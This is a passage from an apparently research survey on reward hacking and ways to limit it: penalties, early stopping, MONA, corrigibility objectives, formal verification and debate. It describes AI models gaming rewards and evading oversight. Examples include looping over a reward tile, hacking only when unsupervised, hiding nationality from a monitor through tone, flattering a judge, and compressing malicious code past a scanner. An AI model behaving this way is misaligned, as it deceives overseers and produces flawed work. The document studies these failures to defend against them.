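Since many reward functions have the same correlation with a given proxy, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst of them. For each policy they find the reward function in this set that gives it the lowest value, and they choose the policy for which that value is highest. In the notation above, the smallest possible gain works out as

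r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

With r at 0.8 and both G and χ² at 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.8, where the earlier bound guaranteed only 0.5.

In the same simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the χ² penalty, and similar true rewards. The better worst-case rewards are unsurprising, because the policies were trained for that measure. A fairer test, in the traffic and pandemic tasks, used 1,000 randomly chosen reward functions at each of several levels of correlation. Over most of this range, their main method had the highest average reward and the least variation.

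The worst-case evaluation leaves out the cases where hacking would be most worrying. If a policy does something that the reference policy never did, the worst-case reward has no lower limit, so Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the worst-case calculation and reported separately how common such behaviour was. They found that agents did less of it when the network that estimates the change in visit counts was trained more.

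Preparing for every possible reward can also make an agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues offer a variant that considers only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It did best when the true reward used only those features, but its performance dropped when the true reward included others. They know of no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and settled on ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

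Another approach is to give the proxy reward less weight where estimates or ratings of an action disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, collects several ratings of it, and discounts the reward when either the networks or the raters disagree. This reduced hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in grid games, and the agent remained competitive on tasks whose rewards were correct. However, the raters were simulated, and the method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. If every rater prefers a pleasing answer to a correct one, their ratings won't reveal the error. Liu and colleagues' experiment with a language model also suggests that this approach has limits, since combining several reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference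 policy.

### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the KL penalty, which was already standard, can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The penalty discourages behaviour that would be unusual for the original model, so the size of the penalty for exploiting extreme errors depends on how rare those errors are.

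For instance, suppose the chance that the proxy overrates the base model's answer by more than t is 1/t³. A new policy can behave like the base model almost all the time but give one of these overrated answers with probability 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is only 0.15 at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore gain a large proxy reward for almost no penalty, while its ordinary answers are no better than before. If the chance of such an error were e^−t instead, the same change at t = 1,000 would give a KL divergence of about 10.

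By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided it has no upper bound. They find the same contrast for an agent that picks at random among answers above a proxy threshold, much as a quantilizer does. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to where it started, because almost all the selected answers score highly because of error.

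They then examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed. They also searched deliberately for answers with extreme scores and found none that would defeat the penalty. Giving the best of these answers 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. But they doubt that errors are independent of the true reward in practice, and warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. A developer can remove the danger in its literal form by capping the reward.

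A χ² penalty also prevents this failure as long as the proxy's variance is finite, because the average proxy reward can't rise by more than its standard deviation times √χ². In the example with 1/t³, χ² is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and keeps growing. Noisy selection lacks this protection because, with many candidates, it converges to the policy that is best under a KL penalty. Jain and colleagues' main guarantee for noisy selection also assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

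### Stopping early

Developers can stop training before the true reward falls, instead of adding a penalty. In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. Developers assume that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. At each stage, training moves the visit counts in some direction. If θ plus the angle between that direction and the proxy is below 90 degrees, every reward function within θ of the proxy is still rising. Training stops when the sum exceeds 90 degrees, because at least one of those reward functions would then fall.

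In the example of the cleaning robot with time for only two rooms a day, the true reward rose from 2 to 3 and then fell back to 2. The angle between the true reward and the robot's proxy, which ignores the kitchen, is about 65 degrees. While the robot has time to spare, it moves straight in the proxy's direction, so training continues. Once it has no spare time, it can gain proxy reward only by neglecting the kitchen, which means moving at 55 degrees to the proxy. The two angles add up to 120 degrees, so training stops with the true reward at 3. Stopping there avoids the fall, but the best possible plan, cleaning the kitchen and one other room every day, is worth 4.

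In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. It also requires the designer to know θ. With large language models, developers would more likely watch for signs of hacking and stop when they appear. But Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking varies between runs with identical settings, so any fixed stopping point is unreliable.

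Early stopping helps little if the model exploits the reward from the beginning. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained four language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on small grid games in text form. In a boat race, the visible reward was for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measured progress around the track. The two larger models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, and ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0 out of a possible 50 or so. A much larger model that drove proper laps without this training had a hidden score of 48, but its visible reward was 24, only about two points higher than theirs.

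The untrained models had scored near the bottom on both measures, so training created the gap but did not clearly lower the true reward. In another game, a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. The largest model learned to earn about 40 on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models being competent enough to find the shortcut at once, so that they never tried the safe route that training might have reinforced. Giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore and showing them more of their past moves did not help. A small bonus for varied output made no difference, and a large one made the output incoherent.

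The study used a weak KL penalty throughout and shows that it was not enough, but did not test stronger penalties. The largest model's runs on these two games also ended before training had settled.

### Could a learned reward withstand optimisation?

These limits would be unnecessary if the reward model were good enough to optimise fully, and two findings give some reason to hope for that. Karwowski and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that the true reward falls less steeply when the reward model is larger or has more training data. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the Llama reward model was still useful with 4,096 candidates on both sets of mathematics problems.

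The objection is that a reward model has to avoid large overestimates on every input the agent can reach, and nearly all of those inputs are unlike its training data. When researchers adjust an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a dog, the result often looks nothing like a dog. Optimisation finds such inputs because it searches for high scores wherever they occur. The Llama reward model that worked on mathematics problems also caused the 12.7% loss on MMLU.

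Developers can retrain a reward model on the exploits that an agent finds, which works well if the first use of each exploit does little harm. But an agent that plans ahead may find an exploit by reasoning, and developers may not see it until the agent carries out the plan. The reward model doesn't have to be right everywhere, though. Underestimates of reward don't attract the agent, and a penalty that keeps it near familiar behaviour reduces the number of situations in which overestimates matter. A more accurate reward model in turn makes it safe to relax this limit on optimisation.

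### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward based only on outcomes must contain before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it. In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

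They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. A policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of the designers' wishes is useless but harmless, like a robot that falls over and stays down. A highly capable agent that maximises an unrelated reward does far worse, because it rearranges the world to pursue something nobody wants. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its average true reward is below a chosen threshold between those of the two baselines.

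Their Theorem 1 states that avoiding catastrophe takes at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is roughly the threshold multiplied by the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome from all outcomes. D is divided by p because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer has to identify about a million safe ones to be reasonably sure that one is available.

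With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.001 for the unrelated reward, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer has to supply about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is far less than the text used to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they assume that each outcome takes terabytes to describe and that the designer needs millions or billions of them. But the amount required depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each description is, and it reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are far rarer than one in a billion.

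The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Theorem 2 relaxes this by allowing known groups of outcomes with equal value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If one group were "the grid keeps running", a capable agent could almost always reach it, so p would be close to 1 and dividing by it would change little. The theorems therefore prove that catastrophe follows under certain conditions, but it remains open whether real objectives meet them.

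Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation at which the agent does better than the harmless baseline. This holds as long as the policies that make up the baseline are not all equally good under the true reward. The proof uses a KL penalty towards those policies, but it gives no way to find a suitable strength without knowing the true reward. The paper also notes that constraining an agent's capabilities limits the value it can produce, and suggests that agents might instead go on learning people's preferences while they work.

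## Narrowing a task so that its reward can be checked

Penalties, noisy selection and early stopping limit the damage from a wrong reward but don't correct the reward. To correct it, someone has to know where it is wrong, and an agent can't work that out from the reward alone. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for agents that observe, in each state, a reward between 0 and 1 that may differ from the true reward.

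Their proof pairs every possible environment with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. The errors also differ, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both environments and therefore behaves the same way. If it averages a true reward of 0.9 per step in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. When the best possible average is 1 in each, no agent can keep its loss below 0.5 in both.

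In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. It could bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is faulty and the reward for showering is correct.

Assuming that faults are rare doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues constructed tasks in which at most two states have faulty rewards and at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more. Even an agent that tries to infer the true reward can settle in a nearly worthless state, because it learns about each state only while it is there and so never gets evidence against a false high reward. If 100 states might be faulty, its average loss can be 0.99.

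The robot could escape this trap by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. Suppose the agent gets faulty information in at most q places. Everitt and colleagues proved that it can learn every true reward if it can ask about each state from a place known to be reliable, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2q places. If q is 2, five places are enough, because at least three correct answers outvote at most two wrong ones.

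The vote works only if the fault depends on where the agent is when it asks. If people themselves misjudge the shower, all five answers are wrong in the same way. The agent also has to ask about every state, and the bound on its learning time grows with the cube of the number of states. In a realistic task, designers first need to reduce how much has to be checked.

### Fewer objectives and fewer states

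Nayebi recommends reducing the number of objectives and states because, in the model, reaching agreement takes more resources as objectives increase and, for some protocols, as states increase. A coding agent, for example, needs to produce working, documented code but doesn't need a complete account of human values.

A short list of objectives is risky if the agent can affect things that aren't on it, because strong optimisation may sacrifice them. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent can do. Cutting off internet access and making a database read-only settles some yes/no questions about the state in advance, such as whether the agent has deleted a customer's records. Each question settled this way halves the number of possible states, so settling ten out of 30 reduces about a billion states to about a million.

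An output filter blocks whatever fails a check, so the reward has to be right only for the outputs that pass. In the earlier example, one in every 1,000 answers was worthless but overrated by the reward model, and picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers selected such an exploit 63% of the time. If a filter first removes 99% of exploits, that risk falls to about 1%. It reaches 63% again with 100,000 answers, so the filter allows about 100 times as many candidates for the same risk.

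This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't learn to get past the filter. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is learning to make money and starts sending out malicious code. A scanner would catch the code, but if developers also train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Developers can reduce this risk by using a filter only to block outputs and not to score them, though an agent may still learn from blocked outputs because they get no reward.

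### Independent parts

Some tasks are easier to check because they divide into parts. Suppose a task depends on ℓ yes/no variables, and so has 2^ℓ states. If the variables are independent, learning one doesn't change what anyone should believe about the others, so people and agents can settle them one at a time. This takes about ℓ steps, whereas treating every combination as a separate case may mean searching all 2^ℓ. With 30 variables, the first approach takes about 30 steps and the second may take about a billion.

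A reward can be hard to check even when its variables are independent, because they can still interact in the reward. Whether a folder has a backup may be independent of whether anyone is using it, but the harm from deleting it depends on both. If a reward is a baseline plus one term for each of 30 variables, a designer has 31 numbers to check. If pairs of variables also matter, there are 466, and if triples do too, 4,526. With no limit on interactions, there are about a billion.

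When only single variables and pairs matter, testers can also set up rare situations instead of waiting for them. Eight well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of values for every pair among 30 yes/no variables.

Wrongly assuming that the parts of a task are independent can hide failures. In SpecBench, scoring the features separately made a database program look perfect even though it couldn't handle them together.

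### Short horizons with approval of each step

In a long task, an agent can prepare a hack in one step and benefit from it in a later one. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a training method that removes the incentive to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an approval score based on an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

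Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid game with two boxes. The agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and earn 2 points. Ordinary training credits the blocking move with the extra point. Under MONA, the move brings only a small time penalty and whatever approval the overseer gives it. The agent trained this way learned to push in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizons.

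Two other experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on held-out tests. The setting was artificial because the researchers prompted the model to start as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

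In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, which the researchers had made a perfect predictor of the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the summary's tone, so it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without using that information. Both methods used the same rewards in each experiment, so the difference came from how far ahead they optimised.

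The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen model used the summary to make each decision, and its success determined the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through the summary's tone. An overseer who relied on a prediction market might cause the same problem, because traders could notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without reporting the signal.

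MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that stored the expected answers, as Codex did with its compiler. Each step therefore has to be small enough for an overseer to judge. The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo once played a brilliant move that top players at first thought was a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

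### Safety objectives in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines a short list of objectives with approval of each step. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are one choice that meets Nayebi's conditions if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the mildest penalty for limiting future options is 0.1.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
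|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down | 34 |
| Access to the off switch | 0 if unchanged, otherwise negative | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 if future options remain open, down to −1 | 21 |
| Task reward | −1 to 1 | 1 |

An agent that acts without approval loses 68 points on deference. It could gain at most 67 in return, made up of 44 on truthfulness, 21 on low impact and 2 on the task. It can't gain on switch access, because waiting never disables the switch. An agent that lies loses 44 points and gains at most 23. The best policy is therefore to wait, tell the truth and keep impact low, and only then to pursue the task.

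Nayebi proves this for a single step in which the agent can only act, wait or shut down, so it can't tamper with the scores. A corrigible agent can also do harm if the human approves everything. Nayebi proves that the agent does no net harm on average if the human switches it off whenever acting is expected to turn out worse than shutting down, and if shutting down isn't itself harmful on average.

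In practice, developers would have to train models to estimate the scores. Nayebi shows that the chance of failure is at most proportional to the error in the weighted sum, plus a term for imperfect planning. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories, so a truthfulness score that is accurate on average but badly wrong in one rare situation would not meet the theorem's requirement. Nayebi acknowledges that the design shifts the risk of reward hacking to data coverage and the quality of evaluation.

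The guarantee becomes much weaker over many steps. Future rewards might outweigh an immediate safety score, so the proof requires the agent to discount them heavily. Even in the most favourable case, the discount factor γ must be below 1/3, so that a reward three steps away counts for less than 4% of its full value. With the mildest penalty at 0.1, γ must be below 0.05. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards for agents that look further ahead, but doesn't calculate how much clipping this would take. The bound on the chance of failure also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With γ just under 1/3, ten steps multiply it by about 30,000. Setting γ to 0, as in MONA, would avoid both problems, but then all long-range planning would have to come from the overseer's approval.

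### Proofs that cover every input

Software developers can sometimes replace a sample of tests with a mathematical proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing such proofs because a small, verified program checks each one and rejects any that is invalid, so a model gains nothing by inventing a step.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. They cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic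 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so sampling could never cover them all. A proof must account for every input, even one that occurs once in a trillion uses, so a fault can't go undetected just because it is rare. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

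But a compression library could satisfy all these properties and still return the wrong file every time. The proofs also assume a particular model of the processor and operating system, and they don't cover programs that use the libraries in other ways. If developers rewarded an agent only for proving that its program never crashes, it could write a useless program that ignores its input and exits, and the proof would still be valid.

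A more complete specification can close much of this gap. For a compiler, developers could require a proof that every translated program behaves like the original. Codex's lookup table would fail this requirement because it handles only the programs it has stored. Writing the requirement takes expertise, but it is usually far easier than writing the proof. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for a helpful answer or a fair decision.

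Mathematics often has no such gap. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results, but the theorem takes one line to state, and that statement is exactly what mathematicians wanted to prove.

### What can be certified about an agent

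No general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and misbehaves if and only if the program stops. A method that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave would therefore solve the halting problem.

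This limit doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is safe. For example, an agent that can only do nothing is easy to verify. The same limit applies to ordinary software, where no method can decide for every program whether it will crash, yet Claude proved that 239 programs won't under the stated conditions. Developers can choose designs they can verify, although Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to such agents.

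Nayebi instead proposes checking behaviour over a limited number of steps. The test simulates the agent many times, adds noise to protect private data, and estimates how often the agent misbehaves. The running time stays manageable as long as the number of steps is not too large. Nayebi considers thousands of tokens feasible, which is about the length of current adversarial tests.

The formal claim is stronger than the test can support. Nayebi defines an agent as safe if its probability of misbehaving within the horizon is exactly zero, but an agent passes the test if its estimated rate of misbehavior is below one in four. With enough simulations, the test can detect agents that usually misbehave, but an agent that misbehaves 10% of the time will almost certainly pass.

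A better threshold wouldn't fully fix the claim. An agent could fill in the answers to a logic puzzle with many yes/no variables at random, and misbehave only if they solve the puzzle. Its probability of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast test that could always recognise a probability of zero would therefore be a fast way to determine whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution, which no known algorithm provides.

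Testers can still aim for a low rate of misbehavior instead of zero. However, confirming a very low rate by random simulation takes millions of runs, and an agent that misbehaves only after the last simulated step would pass every run.

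## Debate and cross-examination as sources of reward

An overseer who approves an agent's work step by step must be able to recognise a bad step, which gets harder as agents write longer programs and arguments. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to help the overseer. Two systems argue about a question, a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both to win. Debate is one form of the multi-step protocols that Nayebi recommends.

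In a common version of debate, a solver answers the question and a critic argues that the answer is wrong. If a share r of the judge's votes goes to the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. The critic therefore earns reward by pointing out a loophole, whereas a loophole in a fixed score, such as a test suite, remains until a developer notices it.

At any given moment, the judge and the critic are fixed, so the solver's reward is an ordinary reward function and, by Skalse and colleagues' theorem, almost certainly hackable. But the critic keeps learning, so a trick that works today may stop working. The method relies on the claim, which Irving and colleagues consider empirical, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

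### A debate about prime numbers

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting the primes below a large number. Suppose the solver claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. It has to say how many are in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong. The critic picks a wrong one, the solver splits that range in half, and so on. If the solver has counted 1,001 as a prime, the debate goes like this:

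| Range in dispute | Solver's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512–1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768–1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896–1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 960–1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 992–1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 992–1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000–1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000–1,003 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000–1,001 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check whether the counts add up and whether the last number is prime. Since 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the solver loses. If it had given the true count, it could have defended every range. Sixty halvings would be enough for a count up to a billion billion. The critic's job is much harder than the judge's, because the critic has to know which half contains the error.

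Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a critic, a judge who checks finished answers can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The theorem assumes that the judge is a suitable fast algorithm that makes no mistakes, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

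Human judges are less reliable. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, training them, and identifying the questions that people judge badly.

### Limiting the honest side's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, drop the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. In one of their protocols, the solver writes out all T steps of a calculation, the critic names a step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side's work grows roughly as T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, so a lawyer could assess a contract of any length by checking a few sentences.

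A second protocol allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose the solver is reviewing research on caffeine and learning. It excludes a study as flawed and predicts that 75% of raters would agree. If the critic objects, raters vote on the study, and the solver wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

The number of votes needed grows with the square of K, which measures how much small errors in such predictions can change the final result. K may stay the same as the task gets longer, but in the worst case it grows with the number of steps. Even with K at 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million votes on the disputed step, although a tighter proof could presumably reduce this.

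Both protocols require an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. They also assume that the raters' typical judgement is right. The paper leaves open what happens if raters are wrong about some questions.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

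RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two unknown primes, illustrates how a dishonest solver can hide a false claim. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The solver can claim the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The critic knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If the critic guesses, and the solver keeps splitting the range, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor.

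Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, because finding factors is obviously harder than running the test. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. An honest solver may also need a long argument, and a dishonest critic can insist it contains an error somewhere. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks is correct.

They conclude that a debate is trustworthy only if random checks would find any flaw in the argument, either because the argument is short or because it fails only when many steps are wrong. Rare failures are therefore still a problem, because random checks can miss a single wrong step that invalidates a long argument. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by making the solver write out every step, which may take far too long for a complex task.

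### Betting on uncertain claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with an estimator that doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

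Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that it is true, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. A dishonest prover therefore can't profit from hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

An honest prover can win under two conditions. Some prover that training could produce must be able to answer all the subclaims correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some small ρ.

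For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however many studies there are. If a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims all being true, ρ is 100. The protocol may reject such an argument even when it is correct, because it can't distinguish the argument from an obfuscated one.

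Three of the paper's authors found an error in the original main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it with a new definition of stability. The estimator's work still grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so each level can have only a few. The advantage of honesty also shrinks as the number of levels grows. With ρ at 4 and ten levels of subclaims, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is about one four-millionth of the stake in the last round. Such a small difference would be hard for any training method to detect.

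Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try training language models with this protocol, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages. The prover barely changed during training, its subclaims were often unrelated to the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn in training. However, models that can't produce sensible subclaims provide little evidence about how the protocol would work with stronger models.

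### Cross-examination and consistency checks

A dishonest debater can also use vague statements and decide later what they meant. Barnes and Christiano address this with cross-examination. They save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so the debater must either settle the details of a lie in advance or risk contradicting itself. With a language model, developers can recreate the earlier copy by removing the later messages from its context.

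In an early debate experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest player won more often when the liar had to commit to an answer. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. In the debates, the two players took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its answer, and 88.9% when the liar had to name a digit at the start.

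Developers can also reward consistency, which takes less work than training a critic. They can put related questions to separate copies of a model and lower the reward if the answers conflict. In the prime-counting example, they could ask one copy for the total and two others for the halves, then check the addition. But the copies share the same weights, so they make many of the same mistakes. A model that always mistakes 1,001 for a prime will pass this check. If the reward depended only on agreement, a model could also earn it by answering every question with "yes".

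*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores another way to do without an opponent, using protocols in which a single system has to convince the judge.

### Training with a critic

The first work on training debaters focused on whether they helped the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that they did on reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate also reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model acts as the judge.

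Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, using a fixed, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the ordinary runs, the judge scored each solution without a critique. In the debate runs, it also read a short critique, and the model being trained learned to write both solutions and critiques. For comparison, another run rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct.

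On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward. Debate's advantage over the judge alone grew after the peak, because accuracy with the judge alone fell even as the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

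When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of the problems, what it learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skills did. They suggest that judge hacking spreads easily because a trick that fools the judge once may work on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

The evidence comes from four debate runs and three ordinary ones, all on mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. It is also unclear how much the critic's training matters. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debate with an untrained critic did no better than the judge alone. But they cite another group's experiment in which critiques improved accuracy and optimising the critic added little. That group selected the best of many responses instead of training the model.

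### Judging with a critic

Debate can also improve a reward without training the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the solver defends its answer and nobody criticises it. They measured the judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct answers and another for identifying incorrect ones.

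| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. In the other three pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for preventing reward hacking, because accepting a wrong answer rewards a model for flawed work.

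Debate helped only when the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues add a mathematics task and report that debate helps judges above a certain level of ability.

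### When debaters exploit the judge

The critic's reward depends on the judge's verdict, not the truth, so the critic may learn to hack the judge too. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

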